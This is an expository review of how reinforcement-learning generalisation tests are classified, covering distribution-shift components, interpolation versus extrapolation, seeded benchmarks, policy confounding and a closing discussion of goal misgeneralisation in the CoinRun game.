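Action noise shows how two labels can describe exactly the same events. Suppose that with probability ε the robot makes a random move instead of the one its policy chose. We can attribute the noise to the policy:

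π̂(a ∣ s) = (1 − ε) π(a ∣ s) + ε/|A|

where |A| is the number of actions. Or we can leave the policy alone and attribute the noise to the dynamics:

T̂(s′ ∣ s, a) = (1 − ε) T(s′ ∣ s, a) + (ε/|A|) Σ_b T(s′ ∣ s, b)

Both versions give the same probability for every next state. They differ only in whether *a* is the move the robot made or the move its policy chose. A worn motor naturally belongs under dynamics, where the earlier version of Wibowo and colleagues' paper lists action noise alongside mass and friction. If the fault is in the software that runs the policy, policy implementation fits better.

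The classification of the target's location has changed even within one scheme. In the earlier version, Wibowo and colleagues moved the goal and the obstacles in a gridworld and called this a change in dynamics. In the revision, they classify a new target location as a change in the initial state, because the environment chooses the target at the start of an episode and the rule "reach the target" stays the same. They define a reward change as a change to the rule itself, such as the deadline they added to their gridworld, after which reaching the goal earned a penalty.

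*CROP* (2023) tests its method on mazes with new layouts and holes in new places, and describes this test as a shifted set of states. Wibowo and colleagues first listed it under dynamics and later under initial state. All three descriptions are defensible because, as with the gridworld's flag, the label depends on what the state includes, in this case the walls.

### Is new paint a change in observation?

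The disagreement about colour matters most for anyone counting tests. Kirk and colleagues treat a new background colour as a change in observation, because the picture differs while the task stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues treat it as a change in the initial state, because the colour is part of the scene that the environment sets up at the start. The observation function stays the same, since the camera still turns scenes into pictures in the same way. They count only a change to the camera or another sensor as an observation change.

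In their revised paper, Wibowo and colleagues apply this rule to 11 studies. Seven change the initial state, seven change the dynamics and one changes the reward, with four studies counted twice. None changes the observation or the policy implementation. Wibowo and colleagues see an opportunity to test these two components more, but note that their selection is illustrative and that such studies may exist elsewhere.

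The count of zero for observation changes is partly a result of the rule. Slaoui and colleagues (2020) changed the background colours in the simulated control tasks CartPole and CarRacing. Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the lighting and some textures, among other things, in the shooting game ViZDoom. Under Kirk and colleagues' convention, both studies include observation changes, so the count rises from zero to two. The reward count also rises, from one to three, if new target locations and speeds count as reward changes. Someone who read only the totals might conclude that none of these 11 studies tested visual variation, and then plan a test of new background colours without knowing that Slaoui and colleagues had already done one.

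Wibowo and colleagues have good reasons for their convention. Paint is part of the world and a camera is part of the robot, so problems with them need different repairs, and different people may be responsible. Recalibrating a camera won't help if someone has repainted the walls. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), which is about adapting robot policies with help from a user, also treats an object in a new colour as a shift in the initial state.

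But the convention is hard to apply consistently. Floor colour and floor friction are both properties of the scene fixed before the episode begins. If colour is part of the state, friction could be too, and a change in friction would also be a change in the initial state. Wibowo and colleagues instead list friction under dynamics, because it affects how the state evolves. By the same reasoning, colour could go under observation, because it affects how the state looks.

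Kirk and colleagues' convention fits the agent's problem better. Suppose one gridworld has a blue floor, and another has a white floor and a camera filter that makes the floor look the same blue. If the pictures are identical, the best moves are the same and any policy will score the same in both. It seems odd to say that they test robustness to two different kinds of change. Methods such as training on recoloured images also treat the two cases alike.

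That argument works for paint and filters, but less well for camera angles. A new angle moves everything in the picture, so the robot has to work out again how positions in the image correspond to positions in the world. Gao and colleagues found that their models generally performed better under purely visual changes than under behavioural ones, but viewpoint was an exception. This gives some experimental support for separating camera position from colour, although it comes from robots trained by imitation.

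Kirk and colleagues' convention is the safer choice for counting tests of visual robustness, because it doesn't group colour tests with changes of starting position. But "observation" alone is too coarse a label for an individual test. A more specific label, such as "observation: floor colour" or "observation: camera angle", lets a reader who prefers the other convention relabel the test.

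## Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

A classification has to cover both which component changes and how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. Suppose a robot trains on floors with friction between 0.5 and 1. Tests at friction 0.7 and 0.1 both change the dynamics, but they challenge the robot very differently because 0.7 is inside the training range and 0.1 is outside it. Researchers usually call the relation "interpolation" or "extrapolation", but they don't agree on the boundary between the two.

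### Three versions of six control tasks

Packer and colleagues built three versions of each of their six tasks:

- In **Deterministic** (D), every physical parameter has its usual value.
- In **Random** (R), each episode draws every parameter from an interval around the usual value.
- In **Extreme** (E), each episode draws every parameter from two intervals, one on either side of the Random interval.

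In CartPole, for example, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pole's length is 0.5 in Deterministic, between 0.25 and 0.75 in Random, and either 0.05 to 0.25 or 0.75 to 1.0 in Extreme. The pole's mass and the force of the push vary similarly. The other tasks are MountainCar (drive up a hill), Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm), Pendulum (keep a pendulum upright), HalfCheetah (make a two-legged robot walk) and Hopper (make a one-legged robot walk). Random represents the environments a developer could reasonably train on, and Extreme represents the unusual ones that appear after deployment. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on Deterministic would struggle in Random and fail in Extreme.

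They trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, which gives nine pairings. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and faced 1,000 test episodes. They measured the share of episodes in which the agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, because a heavier robot can earn a different reward for the same walk. They then reduced the pairings to three scores. With the training version written first, these are

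Default = DD, Interpolation = RR, Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

Packer and colleagues compared two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for generalisation, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt learns mainly from the episodes with the lowest returns, so that the policy performs well in the hardest environments. RL² uses its recurrent memory to adapt to each environment. Each of these two methods was built on top of both A2C and PPO. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with feedforward networks used for every method except RL².

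| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the ordinary algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. The one clear exception in the table is EPOpt with PPO, which had the best interpolation score. It also beat plain PPO at extrapolation, because of its results on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

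Most of the other low scores reflect a failure to learn the task. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2.5% of episodes in the unchanged environment, so its extrapolation score is almost no evidence of how well it extrapolates. RL² was also sensitive to its set-up. In the main experiment it received two episodes in each environment and only the second counted, so its test was not zero-shot. When Packer and colleagues cut this to one episode, the extrapolation score of RL² with A2C rose from 33.5% to 55.8%.

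The more durable finding is that variety in training helped without any special method. A policy trained only on Deterministic usually did much worse in Random, while one trained on Random did fairly well there. In HalfCheetah, the agents trained on varied bodies leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but seemed to protect them from falling.

### What the extrapolation score hides

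Extreme draws each parameter independently from outside its Random interval, so every parameter is unusual at the same time. With two parameters, the possible environments form a three-by-three grid of boxes. Random is the middle box and Extreme is the four corners. The other four boxes, where one parameter is unusual and the other is ordinary, never appear in any test. With three parameters, as in four of the six tasks, there are 27 boxes. Random fills one and Extreme fills eight, which leaves out six boxes with one unusual parameter and twelve with two. If a Hopper agent trained on Random fails on Extreme, we can't tell whether the cause was its motor power, its density, the friction or some combination.

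The score also combines different kinds of test. RE tests an agent with varied training outside its training range, while DR and DE test an agent trained in a single environment. Because the score is a geometric mean, a zero in any of the three makes it zero. With a feedforward network, PPO never succeeded in the default Pendulum and its extrapolation score for Pendulum was 0%, although its success rate was 32% when it was trained and tested on Random.

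Unusual values are not always harder. In MountainCar, PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90%) than on interpolation (84%). Packer and colleagues suspected that Extreme contained many easy settings, in which a strong push sends the car up the hill in a few steps, and a map of the rewards supported this. The ranges they list for the force also support it. Extreme uses forces from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and from 0.005 to 0.01. The upper interval is more than twelve times as long, so if the draws are uniform over the two intervals combined, about 93% of the pushes are at least as strong as the strongest in Random.

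### Later tests with one factor outside the range

*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) fills part of the gap by separating tests with one unusual factor from tests with two. It uses different tasks and a different algorithm from the 2018 experiment. The agent, Dreamer, learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. The researchers varied gravity and pole length in CartPole, and gravity and motor strength in Walker, a simulated two-legged robot.

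Some agents trained only in the default environment. Others trained on 100 contexts, either without the context as input or with it supplied to every part of the learned model. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches an expert trained for a similar context.

| Task and input | Training | Both factors inside | One outside | Both outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, images | Default environment only | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
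| CartPole, images | Varied, context hidden | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| CartPole, images | Varied, context supplied | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Walker, numerical readings | Default environment only | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Walker, numerical readings | Varied, context hidden | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Walker, numerical readings | Varied, context supplied | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Varied training helped everywhere, as it had in 2018. The specialised method was clearly better in CartPole from images, but varied training alone extrapolated better in Walker. The 2018 ranking therefore seems specific to particular algorithms and tasks, and isn't good evidence for a general rule that specialised methods don't work.

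Much of the drop between the last two columns probably comes from pole length itself rather than from adding a second unusual factor. In CartPole from images, every method scored at least 0.94 outside the training range when the researchers varied only gravity, but none scored above 0.37 when they varied only pole length. Every context in the last column has an unusual pole length, while some in the column before it have only unusual gravity. The number of unusual factors may therefore matter less than which factors they are.

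### Independent and linked training ranges

Kirk and colleagues start from the shape of the training set. If a researcher chooses a range for each factor independently, training covers every combination of values in those ranges. With two factors, these combinations form a rectangle. A test context can lie inside the rectangle (interpolation) or outside it on one or both factors (extrapolation).

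The researcher can instead link the factors, so that the value of one limits the values of the other. In the gridworld, training might include white floors that are dry or icy, but blue floors that are always dry. A test on icy blue floors then combines two values that the robot has only encountered separately, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. No such test is possible with independent ranges, because training already covers every pairing.

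Generalisation also depends on whether the factors vary together during training. If friction and gravity sometimes vary together a little, the agent may learn that they are separate properties. If one always stays at its standard value while the other varies, the agent has no such evidence, and Kirk and colleagues expect every kind of generalisation to be harder.

*Contextualize Me* (2022), which introduces the CARL collection of adjustable environments, tested these training shapes in CartPole by varying the pole's length and the time between the agent's decisions. Agents trained on a full rectangle of contexts did fairly well inside it and some way beyond it. But agents were unreliable on new combinations, whether or not they received context information. At long decision intervals, context information helped most with the narrowest training set, which the researchers called counterintuitive.

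### Checking the friction and gravity example

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an example in which the training ranges of friction and gravity are linked. Either one can vary from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two adjacent sides of a square.

The survey describes combinatorial interpolation in two ways. One is that each value in the test context appeared in training, but not in that combination. The other is that the test context lies outside the training set but inside its convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of training contexts.

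These two descriptions don't agree, as the following calculation, which is not in the survey, shows. Friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5 in every training context, and therefore in any weighted average of those contexts. The hull is a triangle with (friction, gravity) corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Kirk and colleagues give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) as examples of combinatorial interpolation, but both lie outside the hull because their sums are only 1.0 and 1.4.

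| Test context | Inside the hull? | Each value seen in training? | Label in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Yes | Yes | Interpolation |
| (0.9, 0.9) | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| (0.5, 0.9) | No | Yes | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.5, 0.5) | No | Yes | Combinatorial interpolation |
| (0.2, 0.5) | No | No | Extrapolation |
| (1.1, 1.5) | No | No | Extrapolation |

The survey's labels fit the "each value seen" column, which describes the whole square from 0.5 to 1 on both axes, the product of the two separate ranges.

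With two factors, the triangle fills half of the square, so the choice of definition already changes the label for half of the possible contexts. With more factors the disagreement grows quickly. Suppose there are d factors, and training varies each one from 0.5 to 1 while the others stay at 1. A context c is in the hull only if no value exceeds 1 and its total shortfall from 1 is small enough:

(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − c_d) ≤ 0.5

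With d factors, the hull has a volume of 0.5^d / d! and the product of the ranges has a volume of 0.5^d, so the hull fills 1/d! of the product. That is a sixth with three factors and 1/120 with five. Someone who uses the hull to define interpolation would therefore call more than 99% of the new combinations extrapolation when there are five factors.

### A definition that works factor by factor

The product of the separate ranges is the better boundary. Let T be the region that training covers, and let Rᵢ be the values of factor i that appear anywhere in T. A test context c is then

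- interpolation if c is in T,
- combinatorial interpolation if c is not in T but every cᵢ is in Rᵢ,
- extrapolation if at least one cᵢ is outside Rᵢ.

The number of extrapolated factors is the number of values outside their training ranges. For example, (0.2, 0.5) is extrapolation on friction alone, and (1.1, 1.5) is extrapolation on both factors.

This rule also works for cardinal factors, where a hull makes little sense because there is no average of a blue floor and a white one. Kirk and colleagues accept this and count only the training values of such factors. Changing the units or scale of a factor also doesn't affect the rule's result, but it may affect the hull's. The context (0.72, 0.72), whose values sum to 1.44, is outside the triangle. If the researcher records the logarithm of each value instead, the hull contains every context inside the square whose product is at least 0.5.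 Since 0.72 × 0.72 is about 0.52, the context is now inside the hull.

A test value can fall in a gap between training ranges, for example when training covers friction from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1 and the test uses 0.6. Kirk and colleagues count this as interpolation along one axis, because 0.6 lies between training values. That seems right for an ordinal factor, but the label should include the gap. The 2018 experiment included a demanding test of this kind, in which agents trained on Extreme and were tested on Random, so every parameter fell in a gap. None of the three summary scores includes that pairing.

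When factors have only a few values, a test environment can be a new combination of values and still closely resemble the training environments. Suppose the gridworld robot trains on 100 of the 150 grids, chosen at random. Each of the other 50 is a new combination of four familiar values. But 25 of the 150 grids have icy blue floors, so the robot will almost certainly have trained on some of them. It has only missed particular combinations of floor, colour, starting row and flag row. This is much closer to ordinary interpolation than a test in which ice and blue never occurred together in training. A claim about new combinations should therefore specify which values the researcher kept apart.

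Finally, T can mean the ranges that a researcher sampled from, or only the sampled contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) draws 20 training contexts from a set of ranges, and most of its environments have two factors. If the draws are uniform and independent, a new value from the same range has a 2 in 21 chance of being lower or higher than all 20 training values. With two factors, about 18% of the "in-range" test contexts would be outside the span of the sampled values on at least one factor. With 100 training contexts, the figure falls to about 4%. Most of these contexts will be only slightly outside, so using the ranges is a reasonable convention, but less so when there are few training contexts.

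### The same context under different names

Published studies don't share one rule for separating interpolation from extrapolation. Suppose an agent trains on CartPole with independent ranges for gravity and pole length, then is tested with gravity inside its training range and a pole longer than any it trained on. Kirk and colleagues would classify this as extrapolation on one factor. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) has a separate "Mixed" category for it. Under the wording in *Contextualize Me*, it is interpolation, because at least part of the context is inside the training distribution.

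Linked ranges cause a similar problem. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines interpolation as testing on values within the limits of the training contexts. If we apply those limits to each factor separately, the icy blue floor counts as interpolation even though the combination was new. A reader who wants to compare results therefore has to check the actual training and test ranges.

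### Which tests should be harder

Kirk and colleagues rank four kinds of test from easiest to hardest, following earlier work by Ke and colleagues. The examples here come from the gridworld.

1. Interpolation on an ordinal factor: the robot trains with starting rows 1, 2, 4 and 5, and starts the test in row 3.
2. Interpolation on a cardinal factor, which means a familiar value in a new combination: the robot meets ice on a blue floor for the first time.
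3. Extrapolation on an ordinal factor: the robot trains with starting rows 1 to 4 and starts the test in row 5.
4. Extrapolation on a cardinal factor: the robot trains on white and blue floors and faces a red one.

They add that a test becomes harder as more factors take new values or appear in new combinations, and easier as training includes more contexts or a wider range of values. More practice in the same contexts helps only up to a point, because it adds little variety. These rules give only a partial ordering of difficulty, which doesn't rank, for example, a new combination of three factors against a slightly higher friction.

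The reasoning is plausible, since an agent has some basis for guessing the next values of an ordered factor but none for guessing a new category. But the survey only expects this ranking to hold and does not test it. Ordinal extrapolation can be easier than interpolation, as in MountainCar. A red floor also should not hinder a robot that receives its coordinates instead of a picture. The ranking makes most sense for comparing tests of one factor, or of factors that matter about equally to the task.

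How much each property matters is hard to judge in advance. *Contextualize Me* trained an agent on the standard Pendulum task, then varied one property at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its usual value. Changes to the starting angle and starting speed made little difference, while changes to gravity and length often caused failure. The limit on the pendulum's speed caused problems below about 0.7 times its usual value, but these diminished abruptly above that point.

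Kirk and colleagues also write that zero-shot generalisation is "unlikely to occur at all" with standard methods when a test involves extrapolation, but this is too strong for moderate changes in physical factors. Plain A2C averaged 64% on the 2018 extrapolation score and 94% in CartPole. Their underlying point is sounder. The training data contain no information about what happens beyond their range, so success there depends on the task tolerating imperfect actions or on a correct assumption built into the method.

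*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) explicitly assumes that dynamics and rewards change smoothly with the context. Its method approximates those changes linearly around a single training context and uses the result to generate training data for nearby contexts. This is reasonable for mass or friction close to the training value, but it has no obvious application to a new game mode, where there is no gradual change to approximate.

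### Links to compositional generalisation

Kirk and colleagues borrow a related set of distinctions from research on language. A 2020 classification by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues lists five forms of compositional generalisation, and Kirk and colleagues illustrate some of them with a robot that stacks blocks. Two of the five forms correspond to tests in this scheme.

Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, as when a robot stacks familiar blocks in a new arrangement. Combinatorial interpolation tests this ability. Productivity is the ability to go beyond the length seen in training, for instance by building a taller stack than before. Kirk and colleagues match productivity with extrapolation on ordinal or continuous factors.

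The match with productivity is looser than the match with systematicity. A robot that can stack five blocks can stack eight by repeating a step it already knows. Changing the friction from 1 to 1.1 does not lengthen the task in this way, and a friction of 0.2 is a change in the opposite direction. A good score on unfamiliar friction is therefore weak evidence that an agent could handle more objects.

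The remaining three forms need more structure than a list of training and test contexts provides. Substitutivity is the ability to replace a part with an equivalent one. A block in a new colour could test it, but only if the colour is known to make no difference to the task. Localism concerns whether an agent interprets part of a command the same way inside a longer command, and overgeneralisation concerns how it handles exceptions to a rule.

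### Is almost every test extrapolation?

There is a more radical objection to these labels. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as falling inside the convex hull of the training data. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions this almost never happens. One theorem they cite concerns N points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of the others goes to zero if

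N < 2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, the right-hand side is about 11 trillion. A Procgen image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. By this standard, an image from a new level is almost certainly outside the hull of all the training images, although game images are not random points in a ball.

Using a network's internal representation instead of the pixels doesn't necessarily help either. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and selected some of its 512 internal values at random. With 10 of these values, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since networks classify such images well, the researchers concluded that whether images are inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model generalises. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise describes image classification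 as requiring significant extrapolation, even with only 64 features.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that this was the wrong space to use, because images with many pixels may differ in only a few properties. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the internal values of image classifiers. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

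Compression can be misleading, however. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, but many appeared to in the resulting two-dimensional pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this problem, because it shows that the compressed numbers keep the information the classifier needs.

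We can avoid most of this dispute in a controllable reinforcement learning environment, because the researcher sets the underlying factors and doesn't have to recover them from images. Suppose a gridworld robot starts in row 2 or 4 during training and in row 3 during testing. This is interpolation in terms of contexts but not pixels, because averaging the two training images gives two faint robots in rows 2 and 4, not one solid robot in row 3. We can still truthfully and usefully say that the test row is between those seen in training.

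Defining the region over contexts doesn't solve the problem if there are very many factors. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the hull becomes useless once there are more dimensions than data points, which would be the case with 50 factors and 40 training contexts. Checking each factor's range separately works much better. With 200 contexts drawn uniformly and independently over 50 factors, a new context has about a 61% chance of being within the sampled range on every factor. Judging by the theorem for a ball, a hull would need something like 670,000 contexts for a similar chance.

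The objection still holds for prediction, because a label describes where a test context lies, not how well an agent will do there. Bonnasse-Gahot found that an image's distance from the training data was a better guide to accuracy than whether it was in the hull. Distance and label can also conflict for contexts. In the friction and gravity example, (0.5, 0.5) is combinatorial interpolation and lies 0.5 from the nearest training context, while (1.05, 1) is extrapolation but lies only 0.05 away. The second is unlikely to be harder, so a test report should give the actual values along with the label.

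### Why random seeds can't support these labels

These distinctions apply only if the researcher can see and set the factors. With seeded generation, the researcher chooses only a number, the seed. The level generated from seed 150 need not resemble those from seeds 100 and 200, even though 150 lies between them. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the only meaningful choice is how many seeds to train on, and they describe three protocols.

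| Protocol | Training seeds | Test seeds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | The full set | None found |
| B | A limited sample | The full set | Procgen, Rogue-Gym, MarsExplorer |
| C | The full set except some held-out seeds | The held-out seeds | MiniGrid, MiniHack, NetHack Learning Environment |

The survey also uses the same three letters to label the shapes of the training set in controllable environments, so "protocol B" is ambiguous without the word "seeded".

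Protocol A is so hard that Kirk and colleagues found no purely seeded benchmark that uses it. Protocol B requires a training set small enough that an agent can memorise it without learning the game. Such a set can still be large. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* page says that agents can overfit to "remarkably large training sets", and Cobbe and colleagues needed up to 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Protocol C mainly checks that the agent hasn't memorised its levels. Kirk and colleagues consider it a weak test of generalisation, but recommend it as the default for all of reinforcement learning because the older practice of testing on the training environment is an even weaker test.

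A new seed can produce interpolation, extrapolation or a new combination. Suppose a generator places between one and ten enemies in a level, but rarely ten. If none of the 200 training levels has ten enemies, a test level with ten is extrapolation on that factor. Another test level might combine a familiar background with a familiar enemy for the first time, and a third might differ from a training level only in the position of a wall. The benchmark averages all three into one score. Even if someone labelled the levels afterwards, there might be too few of the rare kinds to measure performance on them.

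Kirk and colleagues recommend that future environments combine seeds with direct control over some factors. Obstacle Tower, a 3D climbing game, generates its floor layouts from seeds but lets the researcher control the visual theme. In MiniHack, a researcher can specify as much of a level as they want in a description language and leave the rest to the generator. Such environments keep the variety that seeds provide, and the researcher can still withhold a particular theme or pair of objects from training and know that it first appears in the test.

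## New states and broken correlations in familiar environments

A context specifies the environment, but not which parts of it the agent has practised in. Suppose the gridworld robot always starts in the middle row, and the flag is in that row too. The robot learns to drive straight across, and by the end of training it almost never visits the other rows. If its first two moves in a test are random and both take it upwards, it will be in a corner where it has had little practice, even though every value in the context is the same as in training.

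### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues designed their 2018 classification for such cases. On-policy states are those the trained agent visits, off-policy states are those only a different policy would visit, and unreachable states obey the rules of the game but can't arise from a normal start. An agent generalises to one of these groups if, in every state in the group, it predicts its future reward accurately and earns nearly as much as possible.

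The researchers tested the scheme on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points by covering the segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies, and every game starts in the same position. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action from the screen and picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers rebuilt the game so they could edit it.

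| Kind of state | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|
| Off-policy | A person or another trained agent plays for 100 to 900 steps, then the agent takes over |
| Off-policy | The agent plays for 100 to 900 steps, then makes 10 or 20 random moves |
| Unreachable | Remove one to four enemies, or move one enemy along its path |
| Unreachable | Add a segment to the grid, or mark one to four segments as already covered |
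| Unreachable | Start the player somewhere else |

In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left less of the level to complete. The agent did worst with covered segments and new starting positions. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the agent had covered any segment.

The edited games might have been harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent in each one. These agents earned 77% of the original score with covered segments and 90% with new starting positions, so difficulty can't explain the collapse. With enemies removed, however, the specially trained agent earned only 14%, even though fewer enemies should make the game easier. A low score in that test is therefore poor evidence about generalisation.

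Making 50 random moves at the start of each training episode almost doubled the agent's reward in the edited games and when it took over from a person. Training for longer slightly reduced generalisation. These results come from one game and a 2018 network, so they don't show how badly a current agent would do.

### Reachable does not mean interpolation

Witty and colleagues use "interpolation" for off-policy states and "extrapolation" for unreachable ones. These uses don't match the factor-by-factor definitions, as two later papers help to show.

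In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero chance of leading to it from a training start. A test of reachable generalisation starts in such states, and a test of unreachable generalisation starts outside them. If everything else is the same, a robot that starts in row 3 is in the same state as one that drove there, so how the episode began makes no difference.

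The gridworld has examples of all four pairings:

| | Reachable | Unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Starts in row 3 after training from rows 2 and 4 | Flag in row 3 after training with flags in rows 2 and 4 |
| Extrapolation | Starts in row 5 after training from rows 1 to 4 | Red floor after training on white and blue |

The robot can drive to row 5 during training, but it can't move the flag or repaint the floor. Changing any factor that the agent can't alter therefore makes a test unreachable, even when the new value lies between two familiar ones. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that an agent could pass a reachable test by memorising the right action in every reachable state. A good score on a reachable test may therefore show thorough exploration rather than an ability to handle something new.

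### How the best path creates a misleading clue

It is less obvious why exploring the training environments should help in unreachable states. *Explore-Go* illustrates the reason with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that takes the best path in each task moves in only one direction on each colour, so it can learn "on this colour, go down" and ignore its own position.

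The agent can also move between the tips of neighbouring arms. If it wanders before heading for the goal, it sees every colour in every arm, and the colour no longer predicts the right move. The test uses a colour that never appeared in training. Agents trained with PPO solved the four training tasks but did not reliably solve the new one. Weltevrede and colleagues then started each training episode with up to eight random moves and trained only on the steps that followed. These agents did significantly better on the new colour, averaged over 100 runs.

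The same idea, with a separately trained exploration agent in place of random moves, had mixed results on Procgen. Test scores did not differ significantly in 11 of the 16 games, looked better in three and slightly worse in two. The researchers suspected that their exploration agent found few new situations.

A successor paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), reported clearer results in Four Rooms, a gridworld with movable doorways and goals. The agents trained on 200 contexts and were tested on 200 unreachable ones. Starting episodes with exploration improved test scores for both DQN and PPO. It also beat a DQN variant that explored throughout training, even though that variant covered more of the environment. The variant's estimates of future reward were much less accurate, which suggests that an agent needs to visit the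 extra states and also learn the right response in them. The researchers say that their experiments don't fully isolate this explanation.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, studied the same weakness within a single environment and named it policy confounding. In their T-shaped maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour. It can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can tell from its location which signal it saw and no longer needs to remember.

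They define the problem by comparing two expected rewards. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent uses, here its location. The policy confounds this representation if, for example,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side is the reward when the agent's own policy takes it to that location. The right side is the reward when someone places it there, regardless of the signal it saw. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual path always earns 1, but an agent placed there may earn 1 or −1.

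For the test, the researchers added ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other, and PPO agents then often chose the wrong goal. Classified by component and relation, this is a change in dynamics, and it counts as extrapolation because the floor surface is new. But the ice only moves the agent onto squares it could have visited in training. The agent fails because it has stopped using the signal, though the label alone might suggest that it can't cope with ice. In another of their tests, a new starting position exposes the same weakness, but the change is classified as one of initial state.

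DQN agents did well in these tests when they could learn from their last 100,000 experiences, which included many from earlier policies. With only the last 10,000, they did worse when tested in the maze. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the failure in the maze, but not in a task called Key2Door.

In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the left end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the right end. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it is next to the door, so going right from there usually works. The test starts the agent next to the door without the key.

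Suau's explanation concerns the number that training uses to strengthen or weaken an action. For an agent that moves at random, going right next to the door has an expected return of 1 with the key and 0 without it. Many algorithms instead use the advantage, which subtracts the average return at that location, here 0.695:

- With the key, the advantage is 1 − 0.695 = 0.305.
- Without the key, it is 0 − 0.695 = −0.695.

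The rarer case now has the larger effect. When the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time, the two values are 0.006 and −0.994, so the common successes barely reinforce the habit. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in all three of Suau's test environments, while those trained on raw returns did poorly. Most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch. This rescaling removed the benefit in Key2Door and may explain the earlier PPO failures. Suau draws no conclusions about larger environments from these three small gridworlds.

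### The coin at the end of the level

More exploration can't help when a correlation holds in every training level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues created this situation in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but was in a random reachable place in the test.

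The trained agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal. They contrast it with capability failures, such as falling into lava or getting stuck. Both produce low rewards, so the researchers counted them separately.

The agents might have learned to head for the wall next to the coin rather than to run to the end. To check, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

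### Which cell the coin test belongs to

Moving the coin, like moving the gridworld's flag, changes the reward, or the initial state if the state includes the coin's position.

The relation is extrapolation if we measure the coin's distance from the end of the level, because that distance was always the same in training and takes new values in the test. If levels vary in length and we measure from the start, the coin's position and the level's length may each be familiar, with only their combination being new. The first description is more useful because it makes the fixed relationship in training explicit, and under it the test belongs in the cell for reward and extrapolation.

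This label correctly records that the agent had no practice with coins elsewhere, but it omits that "reach the end" earned just as much reward in training as "reach the coin". That omission matters because tests in the same cell can have opposite results. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Coins in the first 80% were still outside the training range, so this test belongs in the same cell, but the wider range had made running to the end an unreliable way to get the coin.

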